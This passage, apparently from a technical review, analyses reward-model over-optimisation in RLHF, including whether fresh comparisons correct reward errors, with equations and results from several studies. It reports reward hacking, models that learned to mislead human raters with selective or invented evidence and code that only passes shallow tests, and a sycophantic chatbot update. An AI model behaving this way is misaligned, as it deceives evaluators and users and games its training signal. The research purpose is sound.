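Whether refitting the reward model on fresh comparisons would catch C depends on when the refit happens. On the unpenalised gradient path, C stays below 1% for most of the first 250 steps, so comparisons collected then would contain few examples of B against C. C then takes over within about ten steps. A refit during those steps might catch it, but a loop that trains for thousands of steps between refits would not. Labels also have to come before the updates that use them, so the last stretch of training always uses a reward model that no later comparison will correct.

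Fresh labels also cannot correct an error that the labellers share, such as preferring C when nobody checks its citation. Wang and colleagues suggest that policies and evaluators trained together often end up with the same blind spots instead of removing them. The learned reward in a loop can then match the labellers' choices exactly while the true reward falls.

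## Whether new feedback corrects the reward model in time

Fresh comparisons may correct an overrated answer once the policy has made it common, but this can fail if the answer reaches the labellers too late or if they don't mark it down. Even after a correction, the policy may be slow to respond if it has almost stopped giving better answers. Each of these failures has occurred in experiments.

### Early evidence from games and simulated robots

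Christiano and colleagues tested their full method, which collected comparisons throughout training, against a version that collected them only at the beginning. In these tests a program labelled the comparisons using the task's true score, so human mistakes did not affect the results. The version without later comparisons did poorly. In the table-tennis game Pong, its agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

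"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that when feedback was gathered only at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. The paper attributes this to poor coverage, which meant the reward model captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses nearly every point, so early clips presumably contain plenty of evidence that losing is bad and very little about winning.

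To guard against a bad start, they also collected comparisons fastest at the beginning of training and halved the rate each time the number of training steps doubled. On Atari games, they fitted the reward model before the policy began to learn, to reduce the risk of "irreversibly learning a bad policy" from an untrained reward model.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, the 2018 follow-up by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, covered nine games. The agents first imitated human players, then trained against a reward model fitted to as many as 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them collected before the main training loop. Persistent reward hacking appeared only when the team froze finished reward models and trained new agents against them, with no new comparisons to correct the models.

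That result favours the optimists, but these agents did not use a policy gradient. They used deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from a large store of past experience. The current reward model computed the rewards for this experience as they were needed, so a correction to the model immediately changed the rewards for old behaviour, including good behaviour that the agent no longer showed. A policy-gradient method that discards each batch after a few updates has no such store.

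Continuing feedback also had limits in these games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must explore a long way before scoring, agents without demonstrations made no progress because their clips showed the labellers little worth preferring. In Private Eye, agents trained with added comparisons performed far worse than agents trained by imitation alone. The gap disappeared only when the team also added automatic comparisons that ranked the human demonstrations above the agent's early clips.

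### Four rounds with a language model

Wolf and colleagues ran the most systematic test on language models, a gold-model simulation with four rounds. They varied what each round inherited from the previous ones and usually repeated each configuration with eight random seeds. In every round they trained the policy using PPO with a very light KL penalty and measured its gold score on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps.

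| Choice | Options | Outcome by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for refitting the reward model | All rounds pooled; the newest round only; a fixed-size sample from every round | Pooling gave the highest gold scores, mainly between 50 and 200 nats from the start; the sample came slightly ahead of newest only |
| Reward used to train the policy | The latest reward model; the average or the minimum of all rounds' scores; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference for reward models with 70 million parameters; with 160 million, the average and the minimum came close to pooling the data |
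| Starting point of the policy | The original checkpoint; the latest policy; a blend of the latest policy and its own starting point | The original checkpoint was the most reliable |

In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy moved beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original checkpoint kept positive gold scores at those distances, however the team combined the comparisons.

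By the fourth round, pooling used 4,000 comparisons, while the other two options used 1,000 each. Yet those two also improved greatly on the first round with no more data. The source of the comparisons must therefore matter as well as their number, although the newest-only runs had four seeds instead of eight. The experiment did not include a reward model fitted to 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers, so we can't tell how much of the gain from pooling would have come from extra data of any kind.

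The gains levelled off after three rounds for most methods, and no design removed over-optimisation entirely. Average scores showed only part of the problem. The team compared the full distributions of learned and gold rewards, because errors among the highest-scoring answers influence the policy most. In every round, the two distributions drew closer as the policy approached the kind of answers in the latest comparisons, then separated again as it moved past them.

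### Why an over-optimised policy may not recover

Policies that continued from the latest checkpoint over-optimised again in the second round. Their average gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth, even though the reward model kept receiving new comparisons. Starting from a blend improved the average, but the seeds that had over-optimised badly did not recover. Wolf and colleagues think the policies stopped improving partly because their answers had become less varied.

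A policy that has lost variety can learn slowly from a corrected reward model, because each answer's gradient is its probability times its advantage. Suppose over-optimisation has left the bread policy giving the fabricated answer C 99.9% of the time and the accurate answer B 0.1%. The labellers then correct the reward model completely, so that B scores 1 and C scores 0. B's gradient is only about 0.001. With exact gradient steps of size 1, B needs about 500 steps to reach half of the answers. Starting from the original policy, which gives B 29% of the time, it needs three.

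Recovery is even less certain with sampled answers, because a batch of 500 will contain no copy of B about 60% of the time. The collapsed policy also produces poor evidence for the next refit. Among 1,000 pairs of its answers, only about two would compare B with C, and nearly all the others would compare C with itself. Pooling keeps the earlier comparisons that contain B, which may be one reason it worked best.

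Restarting from the original checkpoint restores the lost variety while keeping what the reward model has learned. But every round has to repeat the policy training, and Wolf and colleagues note that the reset limits how far the policy can improve.

Repeated refitting settles if it reaches a *performatively stable* reward model, meaning one that a refit on answers from the policy trained against it would leave unchanged. Known theorems guarantee fast convergence to a stable model if the loss is well behaved and a small change in the reward model changes the policy's answers only slightly. PPO can violate the second condition. For example, at β = 0.1 and with the original bread policy as the reference, increasing the reward model's score for C from 0.2 above B to 0.5 above B raises C's part of their combined share from 20% to 84%.

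A loop can therefore overcorrect. If comparisons lower C's score and the policy stops producing it, a reward model refit on only the newest round has almost no data about C and may overrate it again. A stable reward model can also be wrong, because stability means only that labels on the policy's current answers no longer change it.

### A reward model that works only for its own policy

Restarting the policy is also risky. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that a reward model can guide the policy it was trained with but fail to guide a new one. The original policy, which they call the sampler, supplies the trajectories for comparison. After reward learning, they froze the reward model and trained a randomly initialised policy, the relearner, against it.

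One of their tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward mainly for running forward. They varied how long the sampler trained between batches of comparisons while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each resulting reward model. When the sampler trained longer between batches, it earned more true reward, but the relearners earned less.

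McKinney and colleagues suggest that the extra training made the comparisons too uniform. In a run with 8 million sampler steps, the clips mostly had high true rewards, whereas in a run with 1 million they covered the range much more evenly. A relearner starts out stumbling, and a reward model fitted mostly to clips of competent running has little basis for judging which of two stumbles is better.

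The same thing could happen with the bread question. Suppose the policy stopped giving the vague answer A long ago, and engineers refit the reward model only on recent comparisons. These compare B with C and never include A, so A's score depends on how the network happens to generalise. If A now scores 3, the current policy is hardly affected, because it almost never gives A. But a policy restarted from the original checkpoint gives A 70% of the time and would learn to always give it.

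Restarting worked best in the language-model simulation, where the original checkpoint was already a competent policy and the pooled data still included comparisons of its answers. A policy relearning from random initialization in HalfCheetah has neither advantage, so the two findings need not conflict. Restarting is therefore likely to be safer when engineers keep comparisons from the early rounds.

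McKinney and colleagues also tested a small grid of two rooms in which the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The sampler seldom visited the outer room, and single reward models sometimes scored states there much too high. As a result, some relearners earned almost nothing. When the team averaged the scores of five reward models fitted to resampled data, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers' performance barely changed, so evaluating them alone would not have revealed the improvement.

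Both experiments used simple tasks and algorithms other than PPO, and longer sampler training did not significantly worsen relearning in the grid. The results still suggest that testing only the final policy can miss a flaw in the final reward model. The policy may behave well because it was trained on a long series of temporary reward models, and training a new policy on the last one alone may not reproduce that behaviour.

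### When the policy's successes count as failures

When a method trains a reward model on goal examples alongside the policy, improving the policy can damage the reward model. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced such a method, called AGILE. Its agent moved coloured blocks around a grid to follow instructions such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. The reward model was a classifier trained with pictures of completed instructions as positive examples and states the policy had recently reached as negative examples. The agent received a reward of 1 for any state to which the classifier gave a probability above 0.5 of being a goal.

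Early on, nearly every state the policy reaches is a failure, so the labels are mostly right. As the policy improves, more of its states satisfy the instruction, but the training data still label them as failures. If the classifier sees equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the best possible fit gives a state *s* the probability

$$D(s)=\frac{e(s)}{e(s)+b(s)}$$

where *e*(*s*) is the share of that state among the goal examples and *b*(*s*) its share among the policy's states. The agent earns its reward only if *e*(*s*) is larger than *b*(*s*). Suppose one correct arrangement makes up 10% of the goal examples, and the policy has learned to build it so reliably that it makes up 50% of the policy's states. Then *D* is about 0.17, and the reward for building it disappears. Refitting more often would only make this happen sooner.

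Bahdanau and colleagues dealt with the problem by filtering the negative examples. They ranked the policy's states by the classifier's score, discarded the highest-scoring ones as probable successes, and used the rest as negatives. Training was stable when they kept the lowest-scoring 25%. When they kept more, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance started to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps.

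With the 25% filter, the classifier's accuracy peaked at 99.5%, and the agent completed 99.5% of its instructions. An agent trained on the true reward with an extra prediction task completed 99.9%. The policy was trained with an actor–critic method, a form of policy gradient, so this is direct evidence that such a loop can reach nearly perfect behaviour on a simple task.

However, the filter removes every high-scoring state, including both real successes and failures that fool the classifier. Those failures are the examples the classifier most needs to correct its errors. Bahdanau and colleagues acknowledge that keeping too few negatives can remove the most informative ones, and recommend tuning the share kept for each task. In the grid, they could check the result against a programmed definition of success, which a team using a learned reward normally lacks.

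AGILE's results were milder than the relearning failures. After training, the team made all red squares immovable, and success on instructions involving them dropped from 98% to 52%. Training the same policy further against the frozen reward classifier raised success to 69%. The classifier was therefore still useful after the environment changed, though this policy had not started from scratch.

### Accurate predictions, poor behaviour

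New comparisons help only if the refitted reward model learns the right features from them. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied reward models that predicted preferences well from the wrong features. They generated trajectories by adding different amounts of random action to an expert policy, and labelled 52,326 pairs of trajectories using the true reward. They then trained one set of policies on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

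| Task for a simulated robot arm | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models scored the failed policies above the successful ones, so poor optimisation did not cause the failures. In the feeding task, most trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The reward model had learned to favour a smaller *signed* difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, which kept decreasing as the spoon went past the mouth. The robot therefore scored higher by moving the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun rapidly because speed and reward were slightly correlated in the data.

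Tien and colleagues found that the policy's true reward and success rate stayed poor despite fresh comparisons, even though these errors are easy to see in its behaviour and so seem like ones that such comparisons should fix. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with all the original trajectories, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. The reward model's test error stayed very low.

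They describe this as a preliminary exploration, and it doesn't establish why the correction failed. It may have failed because each round continued from the existing policy, an approach that was also the least successful option in the language-model simulation. Or the reward model may have learned a new spurious pattern whenever the labels ruled out the old one. A run that restarted the policy after every refit could help distinguish these explanations.

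### Correcting both models during training

Several recent methods shorten the delay by updating the policy and the reward model together, often without waiting for human feedback. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between training the policy on preferences from the reward model and refitting the reward model on pairs of answers, treating the updated policy's answer as better than the earlier policy's. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a length-controlled win rate of 54.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against those of GPT-4.

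This keeps the reward model's training data close to the policy's current answers, but the labels are correct only if the update was an improvement. If an error in the reward model has just moved the policy from B to C, the new pairs label C as better, and refitting on them reinforces that error.

*Cooper* (2025), a method for mathematical reasoning, trains the reward model while the policy is learning, using labels from outside the training loop. A rule-based checker identifies correct solutions, another language model writes incorrect versions of them, and the reward model trains on the resulting pairs. The method reportedly raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by about half a percentage point. Such a checker works only where answers have a definite form, so the method offers little help with tasks such as counselling, which most need a learned reward.

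Such tasks are the subject of Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Their method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and subtracts penalties from its score:

$$r_t(x,y)=r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-\lambda\sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

Each *h* is 1 if the answer shows a listed behaviour and 0 otherwise, and λ, the penalty for each behaviour, is 0.5. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers, looks for undesirable patterns among those that scored above their group's average, and can add one penalty at a time. A smaller model then checks every new answer against the list, and the method drops penalties that no sampled answer triggers.

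The team trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on clinical counselling and on creative writing. It used external benchmarks as a proxy for the true reward.

| | Counselling: best | Counselling: step 200 | Writing: best | Writing: step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Training on the reward model alone raised the learned reward further, but the policy's benchmark scores fell after an early peak. By the end of the writing run, almost all the policy's stories contained "galactic", whatever the prompt. In counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Under Dynalize, this habit grew in the same way until an explicit penalty for it was added to the list. The penalty worked, but the policy had already picked up the habit by then.

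Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the behaviours found with Dynalize, and report that this did not prevent reward hacking. Dynalize still did better than training on the retrained model alone. This is evidence that removing a reward model's known errors is not enough to make it safe. It is weaker evidence about a full feedback loop, in which people keep comparing the newest answers.

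The method can catch only patterns that a language model recognises as undesirable, and it requires evidence from answers to at least two prompts before adding a penalty, so it may miss rare or subtle errors. Benchmark scores still fell from their peaks in both tasks, though by much less than without the penalties. Frequent correction appears to allow longer training, but 200 steps are too few to show whether it prevents an eventual collapse.

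### Errors that more labels do not remove

Collecting feedback faster doesn't help when the labellers are wrong. Suppose that 70% of labellers don't check citations and choose the fabricated answer C, while 30% check and choose the accurate answer B. The best-fitting reward model scores C above B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Increasing the number of comparisons from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of C's win rate from 4.6 percentage points to 0.46, but the reward model still ranks C above B.

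This ranking is enough to change the policy. The original bread policy gives B 29 times as often as C. With that policy as the reference, the best penalised policy gives C more often than B once β falls below about 0.25.

Random labelling mistakes are less harmful in theory, because the Bradley–Terry model allows for them, but they can still distort a reward model whose inputs cover only part of the task. Tien and colleagues simulated labellers who chose the worse trajectory in nearly 3% of pairs. Policy performance dropped sharply while the reward model's test accuracy remained high, and more noisy data appeared to make the policy worse.

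In another test, the reward model was prevented from observing what happened to the food in the feeding task. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time instead of 97%. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view still succeeded 99% of the time. The policy could therefore perform the task without the hidden information, but the reward model could not learn to grade it, and more comparisons would not have supplied that information.

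Training can also make the labellers less reliable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers about long passages and its solutions to programming problems, both before and after RLHF. Training made people more likely to approve of the answers but did not make them more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

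When answering questions about the passages, the trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On programming problems, it wrote harder-to-read code that passed the simple tests people tended to run. Nobody had trained the model to deceive, but a wrong answer that passes a quick check gets the same reward as a correct one.

Labellers' error rate can rise from one round of feedback to the next. If 30% of labellers catch a fabricated study in the first round, the policy may move towards fabrications that only 10% catch. The second round's comparisons are then less accurate than the first's, even though they are newer. More time, better tools or expert labellers could offset this decline, but repeating the feedback loop alone could not.

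OpenAI encountered a related problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the model noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account, explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

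The ratings were recent and plentiful, and they came from the people the model was meant to serve. But users can prefer an agreeable answer to a useful one, so the ratings rewarded some of the behaviour that OpenAI later removed. OpenAI's offline evaluations and a trial with a small group of users both looked good. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Because the update combined several changes, the account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

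Public complaints corrected this error by leading to the withdrawal. They came from people who had noticed a pattern across many conversations, whereas a thumbs-up rates a single answer. A feedback loop that collects only ratings of single answers could have kept reinforcing the error.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The evidence favours collecting new comparisons during training over keeping the reward model frozen, but it doesn't show how recent the comparisons must be or whether any affordable rate of collection is enough. An experiment to settle this would hold the number of labels and the amount of policy training constant and vary only when the labels are collected. One run would collect all 4,000 comparisons on the starting policy's answers, while others would spread the same number over four or forty rounds. All runs would use a policy gradient and continue well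 past the distance from the starting policy at which the single-batch run begins to lose true reward.

Each schedule would need two versions, one that restarts the policy after every refit and one that continues from the latest checkpoint. Otherwise, the policy's failure to recover could look like a failure to correct the reward model. The main measure should be the gold score at the end of training, because the peak score overstates how well the method would work for engineers who have no gold model and so wouldn't know when to stop. Training a new policy against the final reward model would show whether it relearns earlier failures.

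If new feedback corrects the reward model in time, the true reward should keep rising in the forty-round runs at distances where it collapses in the single-batch run. If it collapses at about the same distance under every schedule, the policy is finding errors faster than new comparisons can remove them. Repeating the experiment with larger policies would test whether more capable policies need more frequent feedback.

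Researchers should then repeat the whole experiment with a labelling model that has a known weakness, such as being unable to check citations that the gold model can check. More frequent feedback probably won't correct that error. If it makes the true reward fall sooner, engineers should spend their budget on more careful labels before more frequent ones.

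## Which reward errors a policy gradient amplifies

An engineer choosing between two reward models usually picks the one with the higher *ranking accuracy*, the share of held-out pairs it orders as the labellers did. In the examples so far, ranking accuracy has predicted training results poorly. The reward models for the robot arm ordered more than 92% of test pairs correctly and still produced failing policies, while the less accurate story judges mostly produced policies that wrote better stories. Shang and colleagues suggest that this happens because ranking accuracy counts every misordered pair equally, but a policy gradient responds strongly to some errors and barely to others, and a few errors even speed up learning.

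### Where the probability goes

Besides a single prompt and exact gradients, their analysis assumes a finite list of possible answers, very small steps and no KL penalty. Each answer *y* has a fixed feature vector φ(*y*), and its logit *z*(*y*) is a weighted sum of those features, with the policy's parameters as the weights. During training the logit changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz(y)}{dt}=\pi(y)A(y)\lVert\phi(y)\rVert^2+\sum_{y'\neq y}\pi(y')A(y')\,\phi(y')\cdot\phi(y)$$

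where *A* is the advantage under the learned reward. The first term is the answer's own push, and it is the whole equation if no two answers share features. The sum adds the pushes from other answers, each weighted by how similar it is to *y*.

In the one-step bread example, the fabricated answer C had a probability of 1% and a push of only 0.017. If all feature vectors have length 1 and C's vector overlaps with that of the accurate answer B by 0.5, then B's push of 0.200 adds 0.100 to C's logit, so most of C's total rise of 0.117 comes from training on B.

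### Errors that do no harm, or not yet

A wrong score is usually harmless if it is below the policy's average score at the start of training. Suppose the bread policy sometimes gives an off-topic answer that deserves −2, and the reward model scores it 0. The answer's advantage is negative, and it stays negative because the average learned reward never falls when training follows the exact gradient. Training still makes the answer less likely, but more slowly than it should. The reward model makes an equally large error on C, which deserves 0 and scores 2, but that error eventually ruins the policy.

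This rule has exceptions. If high-scoring answers share features with the off-topic answer, their updates can outweigh the update from the off-topic answer itself. And if the underrated answer is the best one available, training still suppresses it.

Errors on answers that the starting policy almost never gives are also harmless for a time. Let *Z* be the set of misjudged answers, Δ the largest error on them and *L* the length of the longest feature vector. Shang and colleagues compare training on the learned reward with training on the true one. Up to time *T*, the two policies' probabilities for any set of answers differ by at most ε, provided that

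$$\pi_0(Z)\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10L^2T}}$$

One gradient step of size 1 is roughly one unit of training time. With ε = 0.01, Δ = 2 and *L* = 1, the limit on the total probability of the misjudged answers is 5 in 10 million for one unit of training and 2 in 100 billion for two. Each further unit divides the limit by about 22,000.

The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In the earlier example of a policy that gives C once in a million answers and B otherwise, the theorem guarantees protection for only about 0.9 units of training, but C needs about half a million units to overtake B. More generally, if C scores one point above B and each answer has its own logit, C overtakes B after about 1/(2*p*) units, where *p* is C's starting share. In a network, the protection may end sooner, because reinforcing similar answers raises C's logit however rare C is.

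A policy gradient is more likely to amplify a reward error on a rare answer C when the run samples more answers. A short run may never draw C, and then it gets no direct push towards it. A run that draws ten million answers while C's probability is one in a million will draw it about ten times. GRPO's normalisation then magnifies the push. If one answer in a group of *G* outscores the others and those all tie, its advantage is √(*G*−1), however small the gap in scores. On average, C's logit therefore gets a push of about *p*√(*G*−1), where *p* is C's probability, whereas the exact gradient gives it *p* times the raw advantage. Increasing the group from 16 answers to 64 roughly doubles the push.

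In practice, policies have found such errors quickly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty automatic graders. In one study, a language model judged whether answers to mathematics problems were right or wrong. Five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers that the judge accepted, and this behaviour was entrenched within about 170 steps.

### When a wrong score helps

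Now suppose C cites a real study and deserves its score of 2, so the scores of 0, 1 and 2 are all correct. The policy still spends most of the first 300 steps giving B, which starts out far more common than C. If the reward model wrongly scored B at 0, C would make up half of the answers in fewer than 40 steps.

Shang and colleagues prove that giving a mediocre answer the lowest possible score, instead of its correct one, can shorten training by any number of steps, provided the best answer is rare enough at the start. Their theorem assumes that no answers share features, and that every answer except the best and the mediocre one scores below the starting average. The improvement is more modest as a ratio. If the best answer has starting probability *p*, training takes at least on the order of *p*^(−14/13) time with correct scores and at most on the order of 1/*p* with the wrong score. Ignoring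 constants, the proven speed-up reaches a factor of ten only when *p* is as small as 10⁻¹³.

A mediocre answer may keep the policy from ever reaching the best one if the two have opposing features, but it need not be an obstacle if their features are similar. Scoring B at 0 speeds up learning when C, the answer the policy moves to next, is excellent. When C is fabricated, the same error brings the collapse forward from around step 300 to before step 40.

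The same attraction can make a reward error harmful without causing reward hacking. Suppose a worthless answer is common at the start of training and earns more than the policy's average reward but less than the best answer. The reward model ranks the best answer first, so full optimisation would find it, but the policy can get stuck on the worthless one for a long time.

Partial credit can lead a policy to learn only the easier part of a task. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to follow two instructions at once, where one instruction might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, half points could lead the policy to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn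 both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. On some pairs of unequal difficulty, however, the policy learned both instructions quickly with half points and failed with the all-or-nothing reward.

### A metric that ignores harmless errors

Shang and colleagues used these categories to build a *harm-aware* ranking accuracy. Standard accuracy counts an error whenever the reward model scores a rejected answer at least as high as the preferred one. The harm-aware version excludes this error if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average for that prompt. Computing it requires sampling from the policy, which takes little compute compared with a training run.

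The harm-aware metric was tested by training four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, against each of 13 reward models. A separate reward model served as the gold standard. The harm-aware metric usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than standard accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the available gain than choosing by standard accuracy. But the harm-aware metric's rank correlation with the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

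Another variant of accuracy gave less weight to pairs of answers that the policy was unlikely to write, but it did not consistently improve prediction. Errors on improbable answers are therefore probably not the main reason standard accuracy predicts poorly. The choice of test data mattered more. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, was much less predictive than accuracy on the prompts used for training.

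The metric also doesn't penalize the reward model for scoring the best answer lower than a below-average rejected answer, although training will then suppress the best answer. Comparisons alone can't identify this case, because they record which answer is better but not whether it is excellent or mediocre.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can fail to improve the policy. Suppose it scores the vague answer A at 0 and B at 0.01, and its scores differ widely only between answers that the policy never writes. If the policy gives B 30% of the time and A otherwise, B's advantage is 0.007, compared with 0.7 if B scored 1. With the 0.01 score, moving the same amount of probability from A to B takes 100 times as many steps.

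Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation by the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers. They prove that the time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount, including the true reward, is at least of the order of

$$\big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{-1/3}$$

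Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum tenfold. The theorem covers neural networks that generate text token by token, but it assumes exact gradients and advantages that aren't divided by a group's standard deviation, as they are in GRPO. GRPO's division would undo a uniform shrinking of the scores.

The main experiment used reward models trained on different mixtures of answers from the policy and answers from an existing dataset. It also included a reward model that was perfectly accurate but trained the policy slowly, made by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order. All scores were on a common scale, and the policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

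| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

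Training on the squeezed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold model itself. After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and the negative correlation is partly due to including the deliberately squeezed one.

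Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With a learned reward model, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could then fall. A separate test with public reward models showed that high variance alone is not enough either. The model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in learned reward for every starting policy, but it was inaccurate, and the gold reward did not rise correspondingly. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy, so no single leaderboard can rank reward models for all policies.

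These results give another reason to collect comparisons of the policy's current answers. Reward models trained on more of those answers ranked them more accurately and also separated them better.

### Noise averages out and bias does not

Suppose a grader gives an answer its true reward plus a random error that averages zero. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove that REINFORCE still estimates the correct gradient on average. The noise only adds variance, and the bound on this extra variance shrinks in proportion to the number of trajectories *K*. A systematic error behaves differently. If *g* is the true gradient, *g̃* the estimate from biased rewards, and *b̄* the policy's average bias, then

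$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\tilde g-g\rVert^2=\frac{\text{Var}[\tilde g^{(1)}]}{K}+\lVert\nabla\bar b\rVert^2$$

where *g̃*⁽¹⁾ is the estimate from one trajectory. More trajectories shrink the first term and leave the second alone. The second term contains the gradient of the bias, so overrating every answer by half a point does no damage. A bias misleads training only when the policy can increase it by changing its behaviour.

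The result also implies that, for a fixed labelling budget, a few careful labels add less variance than many cheap ones if the noise variance falls more than proportionally as the price per label rises, and add more if it falls less than proportionally. Averaging ratings from several independent labellers reduces the noise variance exactly in proportion to the price, so on this measure it is no better than grading more trajectories once each.

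The theorem assumes noise that is drawn afresh each time an answer is scored. A frozen learned reward model makes the same error whenever it scores the same answer, so its errors are mostly not noise of this kind.

For graders that mark answers right or wrong, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a similar result for random mistakes. If the grader accepts wrong answers at rate FP and rejects right ones at rate FN, then under GRPO the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is

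$$\frac{J}{\sigma},\qquad J=1-\text{FP}-\text{FN}$$

where *J* here is a measure of the grader's quality, not the expected reward, and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Learning goes in the right direction when *J* is positive, stops at zero and reverses below it.

The formula also implies that the two kinds of mistake do different damage, because they affect σ differently. On a hard prompt where 90% of answers are wrong, a perfect grader gives a gap of 3.3, one that rejects a tenth of right answers gives 3.1, and one that accepts a tenth of wrong answers gives 2.3. On an easy prompt where 10% of answers are wrong, rejecting a tenth of right answers gives 2.3 and accepting a tenth of wrong ones gives 3.1. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), random mistakes of either kind did little harm to a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. Its average accuracy fell from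 48.4% to 47.8% with a 10% rate of false negatives, and to 46.8% with the same rate of false positives.

### False positives that the policy can trigger

False positives do the most damage when they depend on something the policy can control. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, trained agents in three games where the built-in reward is rare. The agents received extra reward whenever a vision-language model, which compares images or video with text, scored their behaviour as matching an instruction. Compared with agents rewarded for exploring unfamiliar situations, these agents scored 41–49% lower, while agents with no extra reward scored 28% lower. In Montezuma's Revenge, the vision-language model rewarded agents even for falling off cliffs.

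The team then compared the two kinds of error using a programmed reward. One version left out the reward for a share of the subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal but added a small one-off reward at the same share of locations on the map. These false positives hurt performance more than the missing rewards did. The comparison isn't fully balanced, because 10% of the locations can be far more than 10% of the subgoals. The team also cautions that such sparse rewards may exaggerate the effect.

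*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) isolates the same mechanism in language models, using errors that a model can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi report that a grader that accepted any answer containing "python" reduced accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%, while a grader that accepted answers opening with "Certainly" held accuracy at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. The damage depended on how often the starting policy produced the trigger, multiplied by the advantage the trigger brought, which is the same product as in the logit equation.

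Not every false positive leads to exploitation. Gupta and Joshi also describe a run in which some incorrect programs passed incomplete software tests. These false positives inflated the training reward, but held-out accuracy hardly changed, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps.

### Gains from uninformative rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with a reward no better than a coin flip. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, although such a reward has *J* = 0 and the model should learn nothing from it. The gain was 29.1 points with correct rewards, 24.1 from rewarding incorrect answers and 13.8 from rewarding only the format.

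Clipping is one proposed explanation for why GRPO training with random rewards can improve a model's accuracy in mathematics. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 and GRPO clips the ratio of new to old probability at 0.8 and 1.2. The token's probability can rise by at most a factor of 1.11 before reaching 1, so clipping never limits increases. It does cancel further decreases once the ratio falls below 0.8. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, so common tokens gain on balance. If the model's common habits suit mathematics, accuracy rises even though the reward carries no information.

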